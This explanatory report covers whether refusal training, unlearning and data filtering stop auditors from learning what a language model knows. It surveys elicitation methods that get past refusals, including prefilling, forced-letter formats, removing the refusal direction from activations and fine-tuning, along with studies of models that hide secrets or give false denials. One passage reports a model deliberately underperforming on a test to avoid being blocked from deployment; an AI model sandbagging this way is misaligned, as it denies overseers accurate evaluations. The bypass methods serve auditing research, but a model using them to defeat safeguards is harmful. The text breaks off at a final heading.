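# Whether training a model to withhold knowledge undermines auditors' ability to learn what it knows

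## How models are made to withhold knowledge, and what an auditor needs to find out

A large language model is a computer program that learns from huge amounts of text and then writes text of its own. Some of what these models learn could help a person do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or making weapons, so developers train them to keep that knowledge out of their answers. Withholding here means any training that has this effect, whether or not the knowledge remains inside the model. It makes work harder for auditors, the people inside or outside a developer who try to establish what a model knows or can do. When a model doesn't answer a question, an auditor still has to find out whether it is refusing to answer or is unable to.

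### Knowing and saying

A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). After training, the weights hold everything the model has learned, and they stay fixed while people use it. When a user asks a question, the model runs a calculation through its layers. The intermediate results, which are different for every question, are called activations. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks one and repeats the process to build up the text, which is all the user sees.

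A fact can therefore shape the activations and never reach the reply. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens in three openly available models that nobody had trained to hide the facts in question. They treat knowledge as a matter of ranking. Take the capital of France, and pair the right answer with each plausible wrong one: Paris with London, Paris with New York, and so on. The degree of knowledge, K, is then

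K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs).

The score can come from the probabilities the model gives to its own output, or from a small classifier that reads the activations. On about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, K was higher when the score came from the activations. The relative gap averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent in a Llama model to 57 per cent in a Gemma model. In 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A model's failure to give an answer is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer, even when no developer has tried to make it withhold knowledge.

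### Where withholding enters a model's making

Developers collect and clean text, train a model on it at great expense (pre-training), and then refine the model's behaviour with much less data (post-training).

In refusal training, which is part of post-training, developers reward the model for declining certain requests and leave its stored knowledge in place. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls it the primary safeguard against misuse, and nearly every leading model has had some form of it. It takes comparatively few resources, and developers can revise it when new problems appear. Its known weakness is that users keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that bypass it. Some developers and researchers train a model to reply "I don't know" where it would otherwise decline openly, which gives the auditor a false denial.

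Unlearning is further training of a finished model, meant to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. The developer supplies a forget set, with examples of what should go, and a retain set, with examples of what should stay. Li and colleagues see it as attractive because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model lacks. Developers also want unlearning for privacy and copyright reasons. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative Model Unlearning* that deleting the unwanted text and retraining from scratch usually takes too much computing. Researchers disagree about whether the methods that require less computing should be called unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term for procedures whose result is close to indistinguishable from a model retrained without the forget set. They argue that much of what is called unlearning only makes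 certain outputs less likely, scrambles the activations on certain subjects, or overwrites one answer with another. The distinction matters to auditors because only the strict definition implies that the knowledge is gone.

The earliest method is data filtering, in which developers remove documents on a subject before pre-training so that the model never learns from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It also notes that sorting large datasets is expensive, that documents get misclassified, and that whether a document is harmful often depends on context. Filtering appeals especially to developers who publish their weights, because later users can't uncover knowledge the model never learned, though they can still teach it the missing material.

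Knowledge is concealed if the model still stores it but does not show it in ordinary answers, and absent if the model never acquired it or no longer stores it in any recoverable form. Of the three methods, refusal training conceals knowledge by design, while filtering and unlearning aim to make it absent. How often unlearning succeeds is an empirical question.

Developers also put safeguards outside the weights. A separate program, usually a classifier, reads the user's question or the model's draft reply and blocks it if the subject is forbidden. The classifier doesn't change the model, so an auditor who switches it off can test the original model directly. With the classifier on, an auditor who sees only text may be unable to tell whether the classifier or the model withheld an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists the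 inability to study a filter separately from the model among the main limits of such testing.

### What auditors do with the answer

Auditors' findings most immediately inform the decision to release a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, worry most about false negatives, which are dangerous capabilities that testing misses, because a developer who underestimates a model may release it with too little protection. The findings also go into safety cases, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that justify the safety of a system. Such an argument might include the step that the model does not know enough to help someone cause harm, which fails if the model has the knowledge but testing did not reveal it.

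When an auditor checks a safeguard, the model is supposed to withhold knowledge, and the auditor needs to find out how much effort it takes to make the model reveal it. How much the concealed knowledge matters depends on who will have access to the model. If anyone can download the weights, anyone can retrain the model to reveal what it knows, so concealed knowledge is nearly as serious as knowledge the model shares openly. Concealed knowledge may be acceptable if it is hard to extract and the public can use the model only through a company's website.

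Elicitation covers any procedure meant to make a model show what it knows or can do, from rewording a question more effectively to training the model further. An auditor's choice of procedures depends on their access to the model.

| Kind of access | What it allows | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sending questions and reading replies | Black-box |
| Control of the reply's opening | Prefilling | No standard label; depends on the interface |
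| Internal activations | Probing | Grey-box if partial, white-box if full |
| Weights the auditor can retrain | Fine-tuning | White-box for Casper and colleagues; partly grey-box for Charnock and colleagues |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue from them. It began as a convenience for programmers, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends it for skipping preambles and forcing a reply into a fixed format. An auditor can use it to start the reply past the point where the model would normally refuse. Not every interface permits prefilling, and Anthropic's Claude models from version 4.6 onwards do not accept it, according to the software vendor Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

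Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to shape a model, and auditors can use it to undo some of that shaping. Casper and colleagues recommend using it to search for dormant capabilities, citing experiments in which a few new examples brought back behaviour that developers had trained away.

A probe is a small classifier, or a single direction in activation space, used to read information from inside a model as it runs. The classifier in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment was a probe. An auditor trains the probe on questions with known answers and then applies it to other questions, so the result no longer depends on the words the model outputs.

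These kinds of access can't be strictly ranked from least to most, since some companies let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its activations. There is also disagreement about how much access is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for text-only access as the minimum because it gives concrete evidence of how the system would behave in practice. That reasoning is sound for questions about behaviour, but Casper and colleagues have the better argument for questions about what the weights contain.

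Outside auditors often get only text from a model, and only for a short time. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have reason to be cautious, because deeper access can expose trade secrets or a model's hazardous knowledge. A developer can also give auditors a version with fewer safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with all requests and kept for testing.

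### What a score near chance means

Most experiments on withheld knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are proxies that test knowledge bordering on the hazardous material or leading up to it, and the team removed anything its experts judged sensitive. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public set. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 of those in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

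Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent on average. Over 1,270 questions, a pure guesser would rarely score more than two and a half points above or below that. When Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method, now better known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), to a small model called Zephyr, its biology score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, which is close to chance but probably still a little above it.

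A score at chance shows that the model's answers carry no information about which option is right. Li and colleagues also infer from a low score that the model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference is reasonable if the test draws out whatever the model knows. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, objects that capability tests rely on this assumption, and that a model hiding an answer and a model that never knew it can give the same wrong output. A score far below chance (25 per cent) would reveal more, because a model could not avoid the right option that reliably without some means of recognising it.

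Li and colleagues scored the model on whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability, without having it write a reply. This method cannot register a refusal, so a model that declines the same question in conversation may still score well.

### A failed question about a capital city

Suppose an auditor asks four models for the capital of France and none of them names Paris, so all four score zero on a count of correct answers. The first has had refusal training and replies that it cannot help with the request. The second was trained to say that it does not know. The third has gone through unlearning and answers "Lyon". The fourth, whose developer removed every mention of Paris from the training text, also answers "Lyon".

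An auditor can at least recognize a refusal. But it shows only that the model treats the question as forbidden, and a model can refuse a question it could not have answered anyway. To test whether the model knows the answer, the auditor might prefill its reply with "The capital of France is". If the model continues with "Paris", it knew the answer, since France has too many towns for a lucky guess to be likely.

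The false denial gives no such signal in its wording. Prefilling may work here too, as may an indirect question. Yoon and colleagues note that anyone removing the fact that Paris is the capital of France must decide what to do about statements that follow from it, such as that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. If a model denies knowing the capital but places both the Eiffel Tower and the French parliament in Paris, its answers reveal that the denial is false.

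All of this can fail on the unlearned model even when some of the knowledge remains. The auditor could train a probe on the model's activations for the capitals of other countries, then test whether it can pick out Paris from a list of French cities. The auditor could also fine-tune the model briefly on other capitals, leaving out France, and ask the question again. If the model now answers "Paris", it did not get the answer from the fine-tuning data. If that data had mentioned Paris, a correct answer would show only that the model can learn.

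The model that never learned the fact should fail all of these tests, and so should a model from which unlearning actually removed it. Auditors cannot tell these two models apart by questioning them, but they might be able to do so from training records, if the developer shares them. The distinction matters little for judging risk, because neither model contains the fact.

One correct answer establishes that a model has the knowledge if neither luck nor the auditor's own hints can explain it, but failed attempts establish that the knowledge is absent only to the extent that the tests would have found it. This is part of why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something, because results depend heavily on the prompts and examples the tester chose.

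### Facts and skills, imposed silence and chosen failure

A model can know facts without having the skill to use them. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score on WMDP may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. A model can also keep a skill after the material it learned from is blocked. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. Blocking those solutions would not remove whatever general mathematical skill the model had gained from them. The dispute over withholding and audits is mainly about facts, which are easier than skills to define, remove and test for, so a finding about facts establishes only part of what a malicious user could do with the model.

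Models can also underperform on tests strategically. Researchers call this sandbagging, though they use the word for rather different cases. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which the prompt ordered the model to give wrong answers wherever right ones might be dangerous. In another, the model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned from its instructions that scoring above 50 per cent would keep it from being deployed. It did worse than it did without that information, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

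Withholding here means behavior that a developer trains into a model for a stated purpose. Someone therefore knows about it and can tell the auditor, or supply an earlier version of the model for comparison. When a model chooses to underperform, perhaps no one knows. The two behaviors can look identical from outside, and both leave the knowledge in the weights, so experimenters often use methods from one to study the other.

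## Three views on whether withholding defeats the audit

Researchers disagree about how much withholding harms an audit. Some argue that withholding makes models look safer than they are. Work on elicitation suggests that an auditor with good tools and enough access loses little. Advocates of data filtering argue that once a developer has properly removed the knowledge, an auditor who reports that the model lacks it is right.

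### Withholding makes a model look safer than it is

An auditor can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that turns up in testing is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce. For a test score, this means

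best score from the procedures the auditor tried ≤ best score from all the procedures a misuser could try.

A misuser who could do everything the auditor did could get at least as high a score from the model, and withholding can widen the gap between their scores. Suppose a model knows 90 of 100 capital cities, and its developer trains it to decline questions about them. It scores 0 when an auditor asks directly and 40 when the auditor finds a better wording, but a misuser with a better method could still get 90. The auditor can't tell from the 40 how much higher a misuser could score.

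In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report test results for two versions of a model. The "pre-mitigation" version has no safeguards and refuses nothing, while the "post-mitigation" version is usually the one the public uses. Because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, tests of the public version show only the minimum harm it could do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) note that finding capabilities by prompting gets harder when developers give access to a model only after safety training and unlearning.

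The argument also depends on the capability surviving while the score falls, and there is good evidence that this happens. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, restored most of the hazardous capabilities of models trained with RMU by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples. But withholding doesn't lower every score. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the pre-mitigation versions of leading commercial models, so they gave the public versions the multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP. The models almost never refused, so refusal training had done little to hide what they knew in that format.

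A high score can also mislead. The lower-bound argument assumes that a model answers correctly because it knows the material, but always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology part of WMDP. A score in the forties may therefore reflect less knowledge than it seems to, and an auditor has to rule out such shortcuts before treating the score as a lower bound.

Che and colleagues borrow their remedy from safety engineering. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load, and auditors could likewise test a model under more stress than its users can apply, by altering its activations or weights. If the public can only send the model text, an auditor who fine-tunes it may recover more than any misuser could. In their experiments, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of 65 unlearned models. All 65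 came from one small Llama model, so the result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that the same will hold for other models.

A method that tends to overestimate what a model knows is suitable for deciding whether to release it. It is less suitable for checking a developer's claim to have removed some knowledge, because fine-tuning can teach the model that knowledge as well as reveal it, and the auditor might then wrongly conclude that the removal failed.

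### An equipped auditor loses little

Elicitation researchers seldom state the milder conclusion this broadly, but their results support much of it. The conclusion depends on withholding being shallow, meaning that training changes what a model says but leaves most of what it stores intact. Greenblatt and colleagues built a clear example, password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden performance without the password. It worked less reliably when good demonstrations were lacking, as might happen if the model were more capable than the people writing them.

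Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, give a reason to expect that looking inside a model will reveal what it withholds. If the model uses the knowledge, it must represent it somewhere in its activations. They trained models to act on a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but said it did not know the user's gender. Tools that read the activations helped uncover the secrets, but prefilling worked better. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which leaves little in the activations to read. This matters for audits of hazardous knowledge because a model does not need to use what it knows about a subject to decline to discuss it.

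The results are also more mixed on models that companies have trained for real use. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally give correct ones. Several techniques, including prefilling and fine-tuning on examples of honesty about other subjects, drew out more true facts, but none eliminated the false answers. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, finds that the difficulty of auditing a model depends greatly on how its developer trained it. Tools that do well on one kind of training often fail on another, so an auditor who has tested them on only one kind may trust them too much.

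An auditor could avoid much of this trouble by testing a version of the model that withholds nothing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this to set an upper bound on risk, with about as much elicitation effort as a motivated bad actor would make. It also concedes that elicitation can always be improved further, which leaves no clear point at which to stop.

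Whether a version of the model exists that will share the withheld knowledge depends on the method of withholding. Bowen and colleagues note that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, in which case they would have to make a helpful-only model separately. With unlearning, the developer can keep a copy from before the procedure, but this copy shows what the model used to know, not how much of it remains in the released weights. With data filtering, no knowledgeable version exists unless the developer trains a second model on the unfiltered text. The argument that an auditor with access to such a version can learn what the released model knows is therefore strongest for refusal training, where the helpful-only model and the released one share most of their knowledge.

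### Removed knowledge leaves nothing to find

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue for data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training text, so a developer can prevent the model from learning it by removing those documents. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing material, which takes suitable documents, expertise and computing power. If they are right, a low score on the subject accurately reflects what the model knows, and filtering is an effective safeguard.

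O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pre-training. The researchers connect this with an idea from the literature on safety cases, that a model which resists many different kinds of tampering probably lacks the internal mechanisms for the behaviour in question. By that reasoning, an auditor can treat failed attacks as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Weak attacks provide less evidence, however, and O'Brien and colleagues say that stronger ones would probably have recovered more. An auditor could also check what the filter removed by using what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning the documents, data and code from a model's development.

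The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so an auditor who finds that the weights lack some knowledge cannot assume the same of a product that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues remark, however, that someone with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) warns that harmful capabilities can emerge from harmless knowledge. A model might infer some of what its developer left out, and an auditor who tests only for the missing facts would not notice.

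Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with fewer resources. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, explain that if a developer removes the knowledge itself, an attacker who strips away the model's refusals should recover little. They tried existing methods on harmless material, such as capital cities, film directors and the programming language Perl. No method removed the target knowledge, resisted attack and left related skills intact all at once. They conclude that unlearning alone is not currently enough to make the safety case for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

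Proud and Fram also point out that changing a model's weights cannot make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch. A developer can only increase the effort that recovery takes, so a claim that nothing is left to find needs to include a figure for how much effort the auditor put into looking.

### What an auditor can recover, a misuser can recover

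There seems to be a conflict between making a model easy to audit and making it safe. What a procedure extracts from a model depends on the model and the procedure, not on the motives of the person running it. If an auditor and a misuser have the same access, the misuser can recover anything the auditor can. An audit could then uncover withheld knowledge only if the safeguard was weak.

The point about motives is sound, but much depends on "the same access", as Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of a capability shows. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate like a professional, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. The definition deliberately excludes anything that only fine-tuning would reveal, although people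 who can download the weights could exploit that too.

When a developer publishes the weights, auditors and misusers have essentially the same access, but misusers have more time. They can keep working on the model for years after the audit ends and use techniques that didn't exist during the audit. A company that keeps its weights private can give auditors much more access than it gives the public, though in practice auditors often get only the model's text output too.

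Even with identical access, an auditor usually has the answers already and wants to know whether the model has them too, whereas a misuser needs the model to supply them. Proud and Fram, for example, trained a model to refuse questions about capitals and other places, then had a smaller model suggest answers and asked the first model whether each one was correct. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the model picked it about nine times in ten. That is enough for an auditor to conclude that the model still has the knowledge. The method would have been of little use to a misuser, because over the whole set of questions it did no better than taking the smaller model's most common suggestion.

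Casademunt and colleagues had a similar advantage in their audit. They compared the models' replies with more than 1,500 facts they had already checked, so they could give credit for true statements mixed with false ones. A person who did not know the facts would have to work out which statements were true. This advantage may be smaller than it looks, since the same models were good at judging whether their own replies were false, and someone trying to misuse them could ask them to do so.

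The conflict also disappears if the knowledge is absent. Neither the auditor nor the misuser recovers anything, so the protection is strong and the audit is accurate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could still provide the knowledge selectively, by filtering the sensitive material out of the training data and putting it in a separate database open only to trusted users. The conflict is therefore greatest for concealed knowledge in models with public weights, where an auditor who recovers usable answers by fine-tuning has also shown that the safeguard can fail.

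### Where the views agree

Much of the apparent contradiction between these views arises because they concern different methods. After refusal training, a text-only audit can mislead, but an auditor with more access can usually get past the refusals. Advocates of filtering can accept both points, because refusal training was never meant to remove knowledge. If a model's training data was filtered well, an auditor who gets low scores from both simple and elaborate tests is probably measuring real ignorance.

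The methods also support different safety cases. Bowen and colleagues distinguish arguing that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards (an inability argument) from arguing that the safeguards will hold (a control argument). Refusal training can support only a control argument. If an auditor extracts dangerous knowledge from a refusing model, any inability argument fails, but the control argument fails only if the intended users could also extract that knowledge.

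The views conflict over unlearning because developers offer it as a way to remove knowledge, but experiments keep recovering that knowledge. Some of this dispute is about what "erased" means. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights are unchanged. RMU meets that test in Dingeto's experiments, though Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of what it suppressed. If erasure means that no method can recover the knowledge, then the knowledge is only hidden in the same model. RMU also would not count as unlearning under Yoon and colleagues' strict definition. Dingeto's definition is useful for a model that people can reach only by text, but it would falsely reassure a developer about to publish the weights.

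### What the researchers still disagree about

Differences of method and wording do not fully explain the disagreement. The most basic question is how much knowledge each method leaves recoverable, which a single score can't measure. Proud and Fram require the model's worst result to stay below a set threshold across every question format and every attack within a stated budget. Two auditors with different budgets could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

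Auditors also cannot always tell whether elicitation has found knowledge or taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their password-locked models had the hidden ability because they had hidden it themselves. They acknowledge that with other models, fine-tuning might be restoring a capability that had been removed. Many experiments fall between training on ten unrelated examples, which can hardly teach a model biology, and training on hundreds of millions of tokens of biology papers, which certainly can. These include some of Che and colleagues' experiments, which used up to 128 examples and drew part of their material from the papers the models were supposed to forget.

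Researchers have not settled whether an auditor can tell concealed knowledge from absent knowledge either. Dingeto reports an internal signal that stays high when a model hides an answer but falls after RMU to the level seen on questions whose answers the model never knew. Proud and Fram found that even after their deepest RMU edits, models could still identify every true answer tested on yes-or-no questions. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Proud and Fram used different models and subjects, and their edits damaged other abilities more than they considered acceptable. But the results do make it risky to treat one low signal as proof that the knowledge is gone.

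The remaining disagreement is over which version of a model auditors should get. Better experiments alone won't resolve it, because developers decide which version to provide. Bowen and colleagues reviewed current practice in 2025 and found that government agencies and other outside evaluators were mostly testing the versions with safeguards in place. The evidence that auditors lose little when they have a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune was of limited help to evaluators who had neither.

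## Models trained to refuse or deny: what prefilling and other elicitation recover

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an auditor who gets past the refusal should be able to recover that knowledge. Experiments mostly support this. But a model that gives false answers is harder to audit than one that openly refuses, and a technique that works almost perfectly on one model can fail on another.

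### How training produces a refusal

Most developers keep the data behind their models' refusals private. The developers of Tulu 3, a model built on Meta's Llama, published theirs, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) outlines the training. The model first learned from sample requests paired with good replies; for a forbidden request, the good reply is a refusal. The next stage paired each request with two replies, one marked as better, and trained the model to make that reply more likely relative to the other. The last stage rewarded correct answers in areas such as mathematics. The safety examples covered 36 topics, from malicious uses to requests too incomplete to answer.

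The algorithm can make a model refuse without touching the facts it has stored, because each fragment of a reply depends on the text before it:

probability of an answer = probability of its opening × probability of the rest, given that opening.

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*. Before refusal training, it opens with "The author of Middlemarch is" 90 per cent of the time and then continues with "George Eliot" 95 per cent of the time, so it gives the whole answer with a probability of about 0.86. Now a developer trains the model to refuse questions about novels. If the probability of the opening falls to 0.001 and nothing else changes, the model gives the whole answer about once in a thousand tries, although what it has learned about *Middlemarch* is the same as before.

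Real refusal training often works in much the same way. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Gemma and Llama 2 models before and after safety training and found that the training mostly changed the first few tokens of a reply. Once a reply was under way, the model continued it much as it would have before safety training.

### Why prefilling works

When an auditor starts the model's reply with "The author of Middlemarch is", it no longer matters that the model was unlikely to write that opening itself. The model then continues with "George Eliot" 95 per cent of the time.

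A correct name is evidence that the model knows it only if the name would have been hard to guess. The auditor's wording can also suggest content for the reply, so Rager and colleagues advise using a separate method to check anything that prefilling turns up.

Prefilling works less well if training has also lowered the probability of the rest of the answer. In the example, if training cut the probability of "George Eliot" to 1%, prefilling would produce the right answer one time in a hundred. Some newer training methods aim to lower probabilities in this way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one that suppresses unsafe text throughout a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average suppression was 9.0, against 3.3 for standard preference tuning, and prefilling worked less well on the resulting models. If developers adopt such methods widely, prefilling will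 recover less knowledge, though the models may still contain just as much.

The format of a question can have an effect similar to prefilling. If a model may reply only with A, B, C or D, it has no room to write a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested this on the WMDP questions with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that requiring a single letter suppressed refusal. This probably helps explain why the commercial models that Bowen and colleagues tested almost never refused multiple-choice chemistry questions. It also gives an auditor with text-only access an easy way around many refusals, although a letter reveals less than a written answer.

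### Refusal as a direction in the activations

Researchers have also found where in a model's calculation the refusal arises. The activations at each layer form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compared these arrows for requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction":

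r = (average activations on refused requests) − (average activations on answered requests).

To remove the direction, the researchers subtracted from each arrow whatever part of it pointed along r. With r̂ for r scaled to length one, and h for the activations, the calculation is

new h = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

The researchers tested the effect of removing the direction r on 100 harmful requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, and the modified models refused far fewer. When the researchers instead added r to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. In these tests, one direction was therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal. An auditor who has the weights can delete it without retraining the model, and the deletion can't add any knowledge of the subject.

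*Minionese* (2026) reviews two later studies. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for refusing from another that registers whether a request is harmful. A jailbreak can switch off the refusal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful reply goes on, and that it is strongest if one inserts, partway through the reply, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A developer could use the signal to stop a prefilled reply after it has begun, so auditors may have to ask the developer to turn this safeguard off during their tests.

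*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds and computed a direction for each. The directions differed, though the refusals shared a common core. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were similar to one another, but less similar to those for replies in which a model says that it lacks some ability or that the request is unclear. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place. An auditor who removes the direction for safety refusals may therefore still get replies of "I'm not able to do that" from a model that can do it.

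### Open refusal and false denial

When a model openly refuses to answer, the auditor learns where to look. If the model instead falsely denies knowing the answer or confidently gives a wrong one, the auditor is likely to record that the model doesn't know and move on.

The line between refusing and denying isn't always sharp. Rager and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it replies, about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. It replied that it wasn't sure how to approach this type of question yet, and proposed talking about coding instead. The reply worked as a refusal but was worded as a claim of inability. When the researchers started the model's reasoning with the words "I know that", it described the protests in detail.

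False denials also weaken the case for deleting the refusal direction. If a developer trained a model on false accounts of a subject, the model may give one of them once it no longer refuses.

### Models with planted secrets

Cywiński and colleagues could tell whether a technique had worked, because they had planted the secrets themselves. They built three families of models.

The "Taboo" models are trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it, as in a party game. The "User Gender" models are trained not to reveal whether the user is a man or a woman. Both families use Gemma 2, a small Google model. The last family uses the much larger Llama 3.3. Its models are trained to follow a second, encoded instruction in each request, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, without revealing that instruction.

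A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It received one question and one reply, any output from the technique, and a description of the kind of secret to look for. For the word and the gender, its score was the percentage of correct guesses. The hidden instruction is harder to guess, so the auditing model made five attempts, and GPT-4 rated how close in meaning the best one was to the real instruction.

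Some of the techniques work on text alone. Cywiński and colleagues prefilled both the model's reply and the user's next message, the latter so that the model continued as if it were the user revealing the answer. They also made the model's word choice more random and gave it a long prompt full of examples of an assistant revealing secrets.

Other techniques read the activations in a middle layer. The logit lens applies the model's final step early, which turns those activations into a list of likely words. A simpler method lists the words whose stored representations most resemble the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which can be given a short description. Cywiński and colleagues also tried fuzzing, which adds random noise to the activations, hoping to disrupt whatever kept the secret hidden.

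The table gives the auditing model's scores when the question asked for the secret directly. Guessing the gender at random would score 50.

| What the auditing model received | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Reply produced under fuzzing | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| Best reading of the activations | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Prefilled reply | 4 | 96 | 95 |
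| Prefilled user's message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

Prefilling the user's message scored highest in every column, but only narrowly beat prefilling the reply for the hidden instruction and the gender. Reading the activations also helped with both of those secrets. Of these methods, comparing activations with stored words worked best for the instruction, and feature descriptions worked best for the gender. The long prompt and the more random sampling added little.

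None of these methods worked well on the secret word. The prefilled models seldom refused, but they usually wrote a wrong word, often "secret". Cywiński and colleagues concluded that training had suppressed the English word itself as well as the willingness to reveal it. The success rate rose sharply when they prefilled the reply and also asked for the word in another language, but asking in another language without prefilling did not work. The model had kept the concept and lost only one way of expressing it, so an auditor who tried only English would have underestimated what the model knew.

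Readings of the activations did much better when the question led the model to use its secret. A Taboo model has to use its secret word to give a hint. The auditing model guessed the word 42 per cent of the time from the hint alone, and about 85 per cent of the time when it also had the words read from the activations. On ordinary requests, the best readings raised the score for the hidden instruction from 24 to 49 and for the gender from 52 to 85. Cywiński and colleagues also took the same readings from the original models, which had no secrets. Those readings gave the auditing model almost no help and often misled it, so the useful information had come from the secret and not from the wording of the question.

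These readings looked better in an earlier draft of the paper, for which the researchers had trained the Taboo and User Gender models without any unrelated conversation. The models' activations then leaned towards the secret whatever the subject, which made the word unrealistically easy to read from the Taboo models. For the October 2025 revision, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material, and prefilling did better. The mix of training data therefore determined which technique looked best. The same could be true of other experiments with purpose-built models.

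The wording of the prefill also mattered a great deal for the User Gender models. In preliminary tests, ten openings with nearly the same meaning succeeded between 45 and 88 per cent of the time. For the hidden instruction, all ten succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. Cywiński and colleagues could select the best opening because they knew the answers. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know them, and would need to try many openings before treating a failure as informative.

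Cywiński and colleagues also had help in deciding where to read the activations. To find the user's gender, for example, they read them at the words "I" and "my" in the user's message. They accept that their models learned the secrets in one short round of fine-tuning, and that secrets acquired over long commercial training may be more spread out and harder to find. But they allowed the auditing model only one exchange, and a person who could keep talking to the model being audited might have uncovered the same secrets.

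### Models trained to give the official answer

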